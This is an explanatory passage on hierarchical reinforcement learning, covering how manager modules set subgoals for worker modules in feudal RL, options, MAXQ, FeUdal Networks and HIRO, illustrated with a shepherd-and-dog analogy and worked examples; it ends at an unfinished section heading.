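# Hierarchical AI systems: how modules set subgoals for other modules and find a language to do it in

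## Hinton's sheepdog and the problem of instructing a module

In a hierarchical AI system, some parts set goals for other parts. In a robot, for instance, a planner may pick the object to fetch while a separate controller works out how to move the arm. The parts usually use different kinds of information, so a goal is useful only if it is expressed in terms the receiving part can act on, and often nobody has supplied those terms.

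A shepherd with a dog has the same difficulty. Suppose one whistle means that the flock should end up at the gate. The dog hears it, looks at where the sheep are standing, and runs and crouches in ways the shepherd did not specify and could not perform. The sheep respond to the dog, since the whistle means nothing to them. So the instruction changes its terms twice, from what the shepherd wants for the flock to the dog's movements, and then to the movements of the sheep.

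The analogy is attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, but only at second hand. No source found for this report gives his own wording. He does not use the analogy in GV's *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022), a long podcast interview, or in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning*, his conversation with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. The version above is therefore an illustration, and its details are not his.

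A module is a part of a system with its own inputs, outputs and internal representation; it may be a sub-network inside a larger network or a whole model. The module that sets a goal is the manager, and the module that must reach it is the worker. The dog is a middle module, since it takes orders from the shepherd and then has to control the sheep. A subgoal is an intermediate result that a manager sets for a worker to bring about (the flock at the gate, as a step towards the flock in the barn). The goal space is the set of all subgoals that a manager can express. The shepherd's goal space is every result he has a whistle for. He may want the dog to leave a lame ewe behind, but he cannot order it without a whistle for it.

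A protocol is a shared convention about which messages a sender may send and what each one means. Grounding is the link between a message and the states or actions it stands for. A receiver can learn one without the other. For example, a dog may have learned that a two-note whistle is the order for the gate, and respond to it eagerly, without having learned which object in the field is the gate.

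In his warnings about AI, Hinton uses "subgoal" in a different sense. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) quotes him describing getting more control as "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals". A capable agent would arrive at that subgoal by itself, whereas a manager gives its subgoals to a different module.

### Why a module cannot hand over its internal state

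The most direct way to instruct a worker would be to copy the manager's internal state into it, without using a code. Hinton's remarks about brains explain why this generally fails.

A neural network consists of simple, connected units. Hinton explains in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that it learns by changing the strengths of those connections. When an input arrives, each unit takes on some level of activity, and the list of those levels is a vector. A latent vector is a list like this inside a network. The network uses it to represent meaning, but nobody can read it as words.

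Hinton built an early exception. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab conversation, he describes a tiny network from the mid-1980s that learned facts about family trees from 104 training examples and represented each person as a vector of six numbers. With weight decay, a training penalty that keeps connection weights small, he could interpret all six numbers, which stood for things like nationality, generation and branch of the family. Vectors in present-day networks have thousands of numbers, and the individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

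Even if a vector could be read, only someone who knew that particular network could read it. Hinton says in the GV interview that it is not much use telling another person that neuron 52 is active, because the other person's neuron 52 does a different job. People instead describe an inner state by naming something in the world that would have caused it, or that it would cause. Someone who reports seeing pink elephants is using "pink" and "elephant" as words for things in the world, and is saying what sort of world would normally produce his state. Someone who says he is angry is saying roughly that he feels like hurting somebody, which is an action in the world. A person can report a thought in either way, by giving a string of words that could have produced it or that it would lead him to say. On this account, "inside, it's all big vectors", and words exist only at the inputs and outputs.

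The whistle fits the account well because it refers to sheep and a gate in a field that the shepherd and the dog can both see, and to nothing in the shepherd's head. This also makes the whistle teachable, since a trainer can blow it and check whether the sheep arrive.

What a network has learned is as hard to transfer to another network as what it is registering at a given moment. In Martin Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Hinton says that one network's connection strengths are of no use to a different network. In the GV interview, he goes further and predicts cheap "mortal" computers that people would grow instead of manufacturing, each slightly different. What such a machine learned would work only on its own hardware. The best way to pass it on would be distillation, in which a younger network trains on the older one's outputs.

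Identical networks avoid all this. Copies of one network can look at different data, share the resulting adjustments to their connections and stay identical. Hinton estimates that each exchange carries around a trillion bits for a network with a trillion connections, while a human sentence carries perhaps a hundred. He made the comparison in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab conversation as a reason to fear AI, but it also shows that the problem of instruction begins when the networks differ. A manager and a worker are seldom copies of each other, because a designer separates them to do different jobs. Once they have different inputs and different training, they can no longer share what they learn by exchanging adjustments to their connections.

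Applying Hinton's argument to the modules of an AI system extends it, because in these interviews he makes it about brains and about hardware that does not exist. The argument shows that one network cannot use a raw vector from another, but it leaves open whether a third component could learn to convert one network's vectors into the other's. Researchers have since tried this with language models.

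### What translation involves

How much conversion a message needs depends on how differently the two modules represent the same facts. In *Represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, a lecture at Stanford, Hinton shows how large the difference can be even within one person's mind. He asks the audience to imagine a wire cube on a table, then to turn it so that one corner stays on the table and the opposite corner is directly above it. When he asks where the other corners are, most people point to four places in a square, halfway up, which describes an octahedron. A cube has eight corners, so there are six others, and they form a zigzag ring around the middle.

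The cube problem is a lecture-room exercise that anyone can repeat. Hinton doesn't report how many people fail it. Everyone in the room knows what a cube is, but they know it relative to one set of axes and the question uses another. Their knowledge is almost useless until someone converts it to the new axes.

The rest of the lecture concerns GLOM, an imaginary vision system (Hinton calls it vaporware) that works out which parts of an image belong to which whole. Suppose that one part of the network has found what may be a nose and another has found what may be a mouth, and each could confirm the other. The nose has a pose, meaning its position and orientation in the image. Sending that pose to the mouth part would not help. The nose part has to multiply the pose by the known geometric relation between noses and mouths, then send the result as a query for a mouth with that pose. The reply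 needs the inverse conversion, from the pose of a mouth to the pose of a nose, before the nose part can use it. Looking for an eye would require a different query. Hinton notes that with many kinds of part, the number of such exchanges grows with the square of the number of parts.

His alternative is to have each part predict the whole. The nose and the mouth each predict a face with a certain pose, and if the predictions agree, there is probably a face. Each part converts its information into common terms once, so the predictions can be compared without further conversion. If ten modules all exchange messages, separate codes for every pair would require ninety one-way conversions, while a common format would require twenty, one in and one out for each module.

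The common format has a drawback, which Hinton describes in Khipu AI's *Khipu 2021 Event Series in AI* (2021). A circle in a drawing may be a left eye, a right eye or the wheel of a car. If its contribution has to be expressed in terms of wholes before the circle has been identified, the message must carry all of those possibilities at once. Laura Culp, a software engineer who worked with him, got a toy version to do this on pictures of sheep's faces made of ellipses. She used supervised learning, which trains a network on examples labeled with the right answers, so the test showed that a network can hold and resolve such ambiguous messages, but not that modules would come to use them without being given the answers.

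GLOM is a system for perception, and parts at the same level, such as a nose and a mouth, don't direct each other. Its downward connections are closer to delegation. Every image patch that belongs to a face holds the same face vector, from which the network has to predict a nose in one place and a mouth in another. In Hinton's design, this is possible because the component that makes the prediction also receives the patch's location. An order can leave out a lot if the receiver knows its own situation, as when a shepherd blows one whistle and his two dogs run in opposite directions.

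### Learning from reward

Many systems that delegate in this way use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. At each step the learner is in a state *s*, the situation as it appears to the learner. It takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, a number that measures how well things are going. Its policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

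A hierarchy has at least two policies. The manager's policy, π(*g* | *s*), chooses a subgoal *g* instead of an action. The worker's policy, π(*a* | *s*, *g*), chooses an action *a* based on both the state and that subgoal. The state *s* need not contain the same information for both. For example, a shepherd on a hill sees the whole flock and the gate, while the dog sees mostly the nearest sheep.

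Reward gives a learner little information. In the Khipu AI conversation, Hinton says that if the reward is a yes or no after each trial, the learner gets one bit per trial from which to set all its connections. He advises readers of reinforcement learning papers to look at the small print beside the horizontal axis, where they will usually find "times ten to the seven", though he allows that methods in which the learner builds a model of its world may change this. Subgoals help somewhat by giving the learner more frequent feedback. A dog that can tell after each whistle whether the sheep reached the gate gets many more lessons from a day's work than one that hears only at nightfall whether the day went well.

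The gradient is the richer source. For every connection in a network, it shows whether a small increase would make the result better or worse, and by how much. Hinton roughly estimates that a learner with a gradient in a million dimensions learns a million times faster than one without. But evolution could never use gradients, Hinton explains, because an organism develops by interacting with an environment outside itself, and nobody can calculate derivatives through that environment. In a neural network, everything between the input and the output happens inside the network, so the derivatives can be calculated.

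If a manager's message is a vector that feeds directly into the worker, and both belong to one network, a designer can train them together by sending the gradient back through the message. If the message is a discrete signal such as a whistle, or if its effect shows only after the worker has acted on the world, the gradient can't pass back directly. The manager then has to learn from reward alone, or the designer has to find a substitute for the gradient.

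### Four questions

Four questions cover most of what matters about how one module instructs another in a hierarchical system, and they have simple answers in the shepherd's case.

- What does the manager pass down? It may be a result, a direction of movement, a latent vector or a paragraph of English. The shepherd passes down a result and leaves the running to the dog.
- Who invented the code? Shepherds did, before this dog was born.
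- How do the sender and the receiver learn it? The shepherd learned the whistles from other people. The dog learned them from a trainer who already knew what each one should mean.
- How does the manager find out about a failure? The shepherd looks at the sheep.

If the flock scatters, the shepherd can't tell why just by looking at the sheep. The wind may have drowned out the whistle, the dog may have heard it and run the wrong way round, or the dog may have correctly followed a bad order. Working out which module's decision caused a success or a failure is called credit assignment, and a manager that sees only the final result cannot do it reliably. A report from the worker would help, but it would be in the worker's terms and would have to be translated for the manager, just as the order had to be translated for the worker.

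### Where the analogy stops

People designed the whistles and trained the dog. Throughout the training, somebody knew what each signal was supposed to mean and could correct the dog until it complied. The shepherd's signals and their meanings stayed fixed while the dog learned them.

Two modules that begin with random connections have nobody in that position. The worker's first responses to a signal are arbitrary, so the manager has no basis for predicting what a signal will do. If the manager tries one and records the result, the record goes out of date, because the same signal has different effects as the worker learns. This is called non-stationarity. The worker has the same problem, since a correct response becomes a mistake when the manager changes how it uses the signal.

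Nobody has a dictionary for a code that two modules have worked out between them. One could ask the modules, if they can answer, but skill in using a code is poor evidence of understanding it. In the GV interview, Hinton gives the example of the words "vertical" and "horizontal", which people use correctly all their lives. When asked whether more metal rods thrown at random into the air will be within one degree of vertical or of horizontal, most people say about the same number. In fact, far more rods are close to horizontal, while far more flat discs are close to vertical.

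Designers can avoid much of this trouble by fixing the list of possible orders in advance, as Peter Dayan and Hinton did for their 1993 maze learner. In other experiments, the agents have also had to invent the code they communicate in.

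## Feudal reinforcement learning: orders from a fixed list

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a maze learner in which every order comes from a list of five. Four are compass directions, and the fifth means "search for the goal where you are". The programmer decided before training what counted as obeying each order. The modules had to learn how to carry out the orders and when to give them.

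The hierarchy was meant to speed up learning. A learner without one has to explore a maze square by square, which is slow in a large maze. A manager that works with whole regions can send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze without exploring everything on the way.

### The maze and its managers

The program divides a square maze into quarters, divides each quarter into four smaller regions, and continues until the regions are single squares. The paper's diagram shows a maze of eight squares by eight. Level 0 is the whole maze, level 1 has four quarters of 16 squares each, level 2 has sixteen regions of four squares each, and level 3 has the 64 single squares. Every region larger than a square has its own manager, which makes 21 managers. Because the maze has only one agent, only one manager is active at each level at any moment.

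A compass command, such as South, tells a region's manager to get the agent into the neighboring region on that side. The fifth command, written as an asterisk, tells the manager to search for the goal inside its own region. The command at the top level is always to search, because the maze as a whole has no neighbors. At the bottom level, where each region is a single square with nothing inside it to search, the only commands are steps in the four directions.

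Each manager is in effect a table of numbers, which it learns by Q-learning, a standard method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. An ordinary Q-learner keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. When it has taken the action, received a reward *r* and arrived in a new state *s′*, it revises the estimate:

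*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, the discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the maximum is the value of the best action in the new state. For example, if each step gives a reward of −1, α is 0.5 and γ is 1, a learner might estimate −10 for going north and −5 for the best action in the square it reaches. The reward plus the second estimate is −6, so the new estimate for going north is half of −10 plus half of −6, which is −8.

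In a feudal manager's table, the actions are orders, and the state includes the order from above. The manager of a quarter therefore has separate estimates for the agent being in the quarter's top left region when the order from above is South and when it is East.

This is also how a command acquires its meaning for the worker. At first, the command South has no effect on what the worker does. The worker then learns which choices earn a reward when South is part of its state. After training, according to Dayan and Hinton, a command's meaning for the worker is how it influences the worker's choices.

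### One order, from the top to a single step

In the paper's example, the agent is in square (6,6), and a move south lowers the second number. The square belongs to region (3,3) at level 2, which belongs to quarter (2,2) at level 1. If no wall is in the way, an order might go down like this:

1. The top manager, whose permanent task is to find the goal, orders quarter (2,2) to go South.
2. The manager of the quarter compares its estimates of the path to either of the two regions just over its southern border, (3,2) and (4,2). It orders region (3,3) to go South. If a wall had blocked that route, it could have sent the agent sideways into region (4,3) first.
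3. The manager of region (3,3) chooses a single step south, to square (6,5). The agent is still in the same region, so the manager keeps control and chooses another step south, to square (6,4).
4. Square (6,4) lies in region (3,2) and in the next quarter, so this one step completes both of the orders above it.

The program then revises the estimates at every level where the agent has changed region, but only if the lower levels carried out their orders. Suppose the manager of the quarter had ordered a move sideways and the agent had moved south instead. The top manager would have had the result it ordered, but its estimates would not change, because a lower level had not carried out its order.

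Some orders can't be completed, such as an order to search for the goal in a region that doesn't contain it, so the program needs a time limit to end them.

### Reward hiding

The first of the paper's two rules, reward hiding, is that a manager rewards its worker for carrying out an order, whether or not the order was good. A worker told to go South gets its reward when it reaches the southern border, even if the goal was in the north. It gets nothing if it disobeys, even if it happens to bring the agent to the goal.

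Reward hiding helps early in training, when no manager has learned where the goal is and most orders are bad. If workers were rewarded only for reaching the goal, they would learn very little until one of them reached it by chance. Under reward hiding, a worker sent south to the wrong quarter is still rewarded for obeying, so it learns how to go south. Low-level managers can therefore become quite competent before the system has ever found the goal.

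Reward hiding also removes much of the non-stationarity that two untrained modules cause each other. A manager may change when it orders South, but South always means crossing the same border, so what the worker has learned remains valid. The condition on revising estimates prevents the manager from updating its estimate of an order that its worker did not follow. Credit assignment also becomes simpler, because if every worker obeyed and the agent still went to the wrong place, the orders were wrong.

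The drawback is that each worker has to learn to carry out every order on the list, even those that will never be needed. Dayan and Hinton admit that this can be very inefficient for some tasks, but they expect the design to be more useful where the tasks change. They describe the result as a rat whose mind is "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who trained animals with rewards.

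### Information hiding

Under the second rule, information hiding, each manager receives only as much detail about the maze as its own decisions require. A worker is not told what order its manager was given. The manager is not told how its worker did the job, but it needs to be told whether the worker succeeded and what the attempt cost.

This keeps each table small. In the eight-by-eight maze, the top manager has at most 20 estimates to learn, one for each combination of four quarters and five orders. The manager of a quarter has at most 100, because its estimates also depend on which of five orders it has received. With so few states, the top manager can learn quickly once its workers are competent. Dayan and Hinton observed that learning proceeded only from the bottom up at first, and then from the top down as well.

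Counting every combination, the whole system stores up to 1,700 estimates across its 21 managers, while an ordinary Q-learner with 64 squares and four moves stores 256. Much of the excess is knowledge of how to make moves that the current goal doesn't require, which becomes useful if the goal changes location.

Hiding information sometimes makes a worker take a detour it could have skipped if it knew the order its manager had received. But if every worker had all the information, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze, and the hierarchy would serve no purpose.

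Dayan and Hinton worry more about what the coarse view leaves out. If a wall runs through the middle of a quarter, the southern border might be three steps away on one side and reachable only through another quarter on the other. A manager that sees only which quarter the agent is in has to give the same order in both cases. Its problem is no longer Markovian, because what happens next depends on more than the state it can see. This can make a task insoluble. They suggest combining their design with a method by Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson that detects such cases and switches to finer regions.

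### The comparison with ordinary Q-learning

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with ordinary one-step Q-learning in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. Both systems had to find a goal, then find it again after it moved. Over 500 training iterations, Dayan and Hinton measured the average number of steps to the goal from all the test positions.

On the first task, the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at the start and much faster later. Most of its early moves did not carry out any order, and it had to learn which orders were impossible. Once the workers were competent, the managers could explore by sending the agent across whole regions. The pattern was similar on the second task, where the system was slow to stop searching in the old place but already knew how to get around the maze. Tests on mazes of other sizes suggested that it overtook Q-learning sooner when the task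 was more complex.

The experiment is better evidence for this pattern of a slow start and a faster finish than for any particular speed-up. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune either system and advise care in interpreting the results. A maze also suits the design unusually well, because nearby squares belong together and the same four directions make sense at every scale. Theoretical support for such hierarchies came much later, in a 2023 paper by Diogo Carvalho, Francisco Melo and Pedro Santos, which they summarize in AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024).

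Even after training, the feudal system did not always take the best route. At square (8,5), on the southern edge of its quarter, the agent tended to go north when going south would have been better. This happened because of how the programmer had divided up the maze.

### Options: naming a behavior

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh published a different design, in which the items on the list are called options. An option has three parts: the states in which it may start, the policy it follows, and the probability that it stops in each state. For example, the option "Leave by the east door" could start anywhere in the room, follow a fixed route and stop in the doorway.

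A feudal command specifies a result and leaves the worker to find a way of achieving it, whereas an option includes a policy for achieving it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) compares its own method with a simple version of options, in which the programmer writes the complete policy for each option or obtains it from separate training. The manager then learns only when to use each option, treating it as a single long action.

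This lets the manager order an amount of effort, such as "take five steps east", which has no particular result to check. The workers also stay the same while the manager learns. But the programmer has to write their policies, which can be hard in realistic problems. If the programmer also lets the manager choose single steps, the manager can eventually find the best possible policy, but the options may then slow its learning.

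### MAXQ: splitting the value by subtask

Dietterich's MAXQ method is closer to the feudal system because its workers learn their own policies. For each subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and how desirable each way of ending is.

His main example is a taxi in a five-by-five grid that has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked places and deliver them to another. The taxi receives a reward of −1 for each action and 20 for a delivery. The task has two subtasks, Get and Put, and both use a third, Navigate, which drives the taxi to a given place.

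MAXQ splits the value of a choice into two parts:

*Q*(*i*, *s*, *a*) = *V*(*a*, *s*) + *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*)

Here *V*(*a*, *s*) is the reward expected while subtask *a* is running, and *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*) is the reward expected afterwards, until the larger subtask *i* is finished. Suppose the taxi is one square from its passenger, and the destination is seven squares beyond that. Driving the one square gives a reward of −1 and completes Navigate, so the completion term for Navigate is 0. Completing Get then requires only the pickup, which gives another −1. Completing the whole task after that gives 12, which is 20 for the delivery minus 7 for the moves and 1 for putting the passenger down. The total is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

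MAXQ adds up penalties across levels, so a manager's choice of order can reflect the penalties that lower levels will incur in carrying it out. A feudal manager chooses orders using only the values learned at its own level. Dietterich attributes MAXQ's better performance on Dayan and Hinton's task to this difference.

The taxi experiments are also good evidence for information hiding, because the hierarchy sped up learning only when each subtask left out the parts of the state it didn't need. Dietterich made the problem harder with unreliable steering and a passenger who sometimes changed destination on the way, and averaged 100 training runs. When every subtask used the full state, MAXQ had to store 14,000 values, compared with 3,000 for ordinary Q-learning, and took longer to learn. When each subtask used only the relevant information, MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed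 in about 40,000 steps, and ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long to reach the same level. Navigate, for instance, doesn't need any information about the passenger, and leaving it out cuts its table from 8,000 values to 400.

However, a module that ignores part of the state may be unable to predict a penalty. Dietterich gives the example of a taxi that receives a penalty of 20 if it runs out of fuel. The penalty arrives while Navigate is driving, but Navigate can't consistently predict it without information about the fuel level. The top level decides when to refuel. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to do the credit assignment by specifying which level receives which part of the reward.

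### Two doors

A worker can obey an order perfectly and still waste time. Suppose that a manager wants the agent to reach a destination in the next room and orders its worker to leave the present one. The room has two doors:

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from there to the destination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The worker takes the near door because it was ordered to leave and is penalized for each step. Once the agent is outside, the manager finds the shortest route from there. Both do their own jobs as well as possible, but the journey takes 13 steps instead of 9.

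Dietterich uses a similar pair of rooms to separate two standards for a policy. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask is carried out in the best way, given how the subtasks below it are carried out. The 13-step journey meets this standard. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy permits. Here that is the 9-step journey, because an order to leave the room permits either door. He also gives the example of someone sent out for milk who goes to the nearest shop, although a more distant one also sells the film that is next on the list.

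Several methods can recover the four lost steps. The programmer could penalize the worker for the distance remaining at each door, 10 for the near one and 4 for the far one, and the worker would then choose the far door. But to set those penalties, the programmer must already know much of the solution. In 1995, Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed a method that starts with guesses, solves the problem, corrects the guesses and repeats. It finds the hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the problem repeatedly may take as long as solving it without a hierarchy.

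A longer list of orders would also help. If the manager could order "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door" separately, it would learn that the far door makes the journey shorter. Options also work well, provided someone has written one for each door. If the only option is a fixed route through the near door, the shortest journey the hierarchy allows is 13 steps, and a policy that takes 13 steps still counts as hierarchically optimal.

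The worker could instead be given the destination, but it would then have to learn a separate way of leaving the room for each destination, and it could not reuse what it learned on one journey for another. Dietterich accepts recursive optimality for this reason, though he concedes that the loss in performance can be arbitrarily large if the programmer describes the subtasks badly.

### What the programmer supplied

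It is easy to define subtasks badly. In one of Dietterich's examples, an agent has to cross from a left-hand room to a goal in a right-hand room. The subtask for the left room ends when the agent leaves it. If the subtask for the right room ends when the agent either reaches the goal or leaves the room, then unless the agent is already close to the goal, the quickest way to finish is to go back through the door. The agent then goes back and forth between the rooms forever.

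The choice of list still matters in much later work. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) applied the feudal idea to groups of agents, with a manager that sets subgoals for workers acting at the same time. This system scaled better than ones in which all agents share a reward, but only "given an adequate set of subgoals from which to choose". The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) points out that a poorly matched hierarchy can slow learning or rule out the best behavior. In its example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Most of the methods it covers try to discover useful subtasks from experience, from recorded data or with the help of language models.

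Dayan and Hinton suggested that a manager could record which states its orders had led to and then set those states as goals, as long as it rewarded its worker consistently for reaching them. Later systems let the manager learn its goals as vectors. In the 1993 maze, however, the programmer drew the regions, chose the five commands and wrote the test for obeying each one. The worker had to learn how to go South, but the two modules did not have to develop a shared meaning for South, and they could not add a sixth command if the five were not enough.

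## FeUdal Networks, HIRO and Director: goals as learned vectors

A manager that chooses goals from a hand-written list can set only the ones the programmer thought of. If its goals are vectors instead, it can set far more of them, including some nobody anticipated. The designer still has to decide what the numbers in a goal refer to and how to measure whether the worker has reached it.

Three systems built between 2017 and 2022 represent goals differently. In FeUdal Networks, a goal is a direction in a space that the manager learns. In HIRO, it is a change in a robot's position and posture. In Director, it is a short code that one network expands into a full description of a situation. A learned model of the world can then turn that description into a picture.

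### FeUdal Networks: a direction to move in

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe a neural network with a manager and a worker that learn to play video games. Both modules receive the screen through a shared image-processing network. At each step *t*, the manager converts this input into a latent vector, *s*(*t*), which describes the situation, and outputs a goal, *g*(*t*), which always has length 1 and so specifies only a direction. The worker learns to act so that *s* has moved in that direction *c* steps later (10 in the experiments).

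The worker has its own representation, so the network has to translate the goal. It adds up the most recent goals and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix to get a much shorter vector of 16 numbers. The worker also computes a vector of 16 numbers for each action it could take. The dot product of the two vectors is the action's score, and the worker is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. The goal therefore acts directly on the worker's computation, as in controllers that steer a language model by changing its activations.

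Gradients from the worker's actions train the matrix, so the translation is learned as part of the worker's training. FeUdal Networks omits the constant term that such a conversion usually includes, because with one, the network could produce the same 16 numbers for every goal, and the worker's actions could stop depending on the manager's goals.

The designers could also have trained the manager by sending the worker's gradient back through the goal. They decided against it because the goal would then have been just another internal variable, with no meaning as an instruction. The manager instead has its own update rule:

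∇*g*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) ∇<sub>θ</sub> cos(*s*(*t* + *c*) − *s*(*t*), *g*(*t*))

Here θ stands for the manager's connection strengths, and *A*(*t*), the advantage, is how much more reward the agent collected than the manager had predicted. The cosine measures how similar two directions are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the manager's description has only two numbers. The manager sets a goal in the direction (1, 0), and over the next ten steps the description changes by (3, 4). The cosine of the angle between them is 3/5. If the agent did better than predicted, the update turns the manager's future goals in that situation towards (3, 4), the direction the agent actually moved. If it did worse, the update turns them away from that direction.

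This works only if the worker comes to follow its orders, so the worker receives a reward for doing so:

*r*(*t*) = (1/*c*) Σ cos(*s*(*t*) − *s*(*t* − *i*), *g*(*t* − *i*)), summed over *i* from 1 to *c*

For each of the last *c* goals, the formula compares the direction ordered with the movement since the order, and then takes the average.

Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions as goals because a worker can shift the situation in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places. In Seaquest, a submarine game, one learned goal made the worker surface for air.

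### Outside reward and the results on games

Under the 1993 rule of reward hiding, a worker earned its reward only by obeying. The worker in FeUdal Networks maximizes the game's reward plus its reward for obeying, which is multiplied by a weight α between 0 and 1. When Vezhnevets and colleagues removed the game's reward, the system performed worse. Higher values of α went with higher scores in Gravitar and Amidar, while a lower value was best in some other games. The game's reward probably helps because a direction for the next ten steps leaves out details that affect the score, such as when to dodge.

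"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" compares its system with an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, of about the same size. Each was trained 100 times with randomly chosen settings, and the learning curves average the best five runs. The difference was clearest in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to get past several traps to reach the first reward, a key. FeUdal Networks solved the first room within 200 million observations and later scored up to 2,600 points. The LSTM needed more than 300 million observations to reach 400 points, then stayed there until about 900 million. Two of the learned subgoals were near the ladder and the key, which another team had chosen by hand as subgoals in 2016.

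The results on other Atari games were mixed. FeUdal Networks did much better than the LSTM in Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar, and its best score in Frostbite was seven times the best score of any LSTM. The two systems scored about the same in Hero and Space Invaders. The LSTM did better in Alien, and also in Seaquest and Breakout, where quick rewards seem to matter more than long plans.

FeUdal Networks also learned faster and scored higher than the LSTM on four memory tasks in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment. In one, the agent has to find a hidden platform in a round pool, then find it again from a new starting point. After finding it once, FeUdal Networks searched along a circle at the platform's distance from the center. The LSTM circled at roughly the same radius every time, apparently without using its memory.

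Tests of altered versions of the system give some support to the design. The system did significantly worse when the manager was trained through the worker's gradient, with no reward to the worker for following the manager's goals. It also did significantly worse when goals specified a point instead of a direction. However, the worker in the full system also learned from the game's reward, so a high score doesn't show how much the goals contributed.

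### HIRO: a change in the raw state

When the goal space is learned, the manager's description of the situation captures nothing useful at first, so rewarding the worker for changing that description in a given direction teaches the worker little. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem with a system called HIRO, which expresses its goals in the numbers the environment already provides.

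Their test robot is a simulated four-legged "ant", and a goal *g*(*t*) is a desired change in the positions of its body and limbs. The worker's target is *s*(*t*) + *g*(*t*), where *s*(*t*) is now the raw state. Its reward is the negative of the distance that remains after each step:

*r*(*t*) = −‖*s*(*t*) + *g*(*t*) − *s*(*t* + 1)‖

After each step, the program subtracts the robot's movement from the goal, so the target stays in the same place. A goal of three meters forward becomes two meters once the robot has moved one. The manager issues a new goal after a fixed number of steps.

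The manager and the worker use the same coordinates, so they don't need to learn a code for goals. The worker can also learn to reach goals from the start, before the manager has learned which goals are useful. The remaining problem is non-stationarity, because the worker's behavior changes while it is still learning.

It matters more in HIRO because HIRO uses off-policy learning, which stores trials and learns from them many times. This generally needs much less experience than using each trial once and discarding it. A manager's record contains a state, an order, the reward that followed and the state when the order ended. But the record also depends on how skilled the worker was at the time. If an untrained worker once responded to an order to go forward by stumbling sideways, the manager may learn from that record to avoid an order that the present worker would carry out perfectly.

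### Relabeling an old order

HIRO corrects such a record by changing the order in it. For each record it uses, the program does the following:

1. It makes a list of ten candidate orders. One is the original order, one is the change that actually happened, and eight are random variations on that change.
2. For each candidate, it calculates what the present worker would do in each of the recorded states.
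3. It adds up the squared differences between those actions and the recorded ones.
4. It replaces the original order with the candidate that has the lowest total, and leaves the recorded states and the reward unchanged.

Because the worker's actions include some random noise, the lowest total marks the candidate under which the recorded actions are most probable.

For example, suppose that a robot moves along a line, and its manager gives an order every two steps. In an old record the robot was at 0, the order was +8, and the worker moved 2 and then 1, so the robot finished at 3. The worker has improved since then, and now covers half of the remaining distance with each step. Three of the ten candidates compare as follows:

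| Candidate order | What the present worker would do | Squared differences from 2 and 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 (the original order) | 4, then 3 | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| +3 (the actual change) | 1.5, then 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 | 0.5 |
| +4 (a random variation) | 2, then 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

The second action in each row starts from the recorded position, 2. With the order +8, for instance, the robot still has 6 to go, so the present worker would move 3.

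The program changes the order in the record to +4. The record is now true of the present worker, which moves the robot from 0 to 3 when given an order of +4. The manager can learn from it that this worker stops short and that a move of 3 requires an order of +4.

A simpler method, hindsight relabeling, would have changed the goal to +3, as if the worker had been told to do what it did. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares the two approaches, but only in a U-shaped ant maze. Both sped up learning compared with no relabeling, and HIRO's approach did better than hindsight relabeling.

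### How well HIRO worked

After ten million steps of training, HIRO's best policies reached the end of a maze in 99% of attempts. They succeeded in 92% of attempts at Ant Push, where walking straight ahead pushes a block into the robot's way, and 66% at Ant Fall, where the robot has to push a block into a chasm and use it as a bridge. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

Nachum and colleagues also tested the main ideas of FeUdal Networks on these tasks. The combined ideas had a 0% success rate in the maze, Ant Push and Ant Fall, as did a version of HIRO whose only change was a learned goal space. This is evidence that raw goals suit the ant, but weak evidence against FeUdal Networks, because the original code wasn't available and the team rebuilt the ideas inside HIRO's program without the manager's special memory. FeUdal Networks was also designed for games seen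 as images, while HIRO's tasks provide exact coordinates.

Relabeling helped less than the argument for it would lead one to expect. HIRO did quite well without it, and the benefit was clear only in the harder tasks, Ant Push and Ant Fall. Another way to deal with non-stationarity is to train the worker first and then freeze it. That worked better than relabeling in a simple task where the ant collects apples, but worse in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker has to keep learning new movements as the ant reaches new places.

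### What a goal space can leave out

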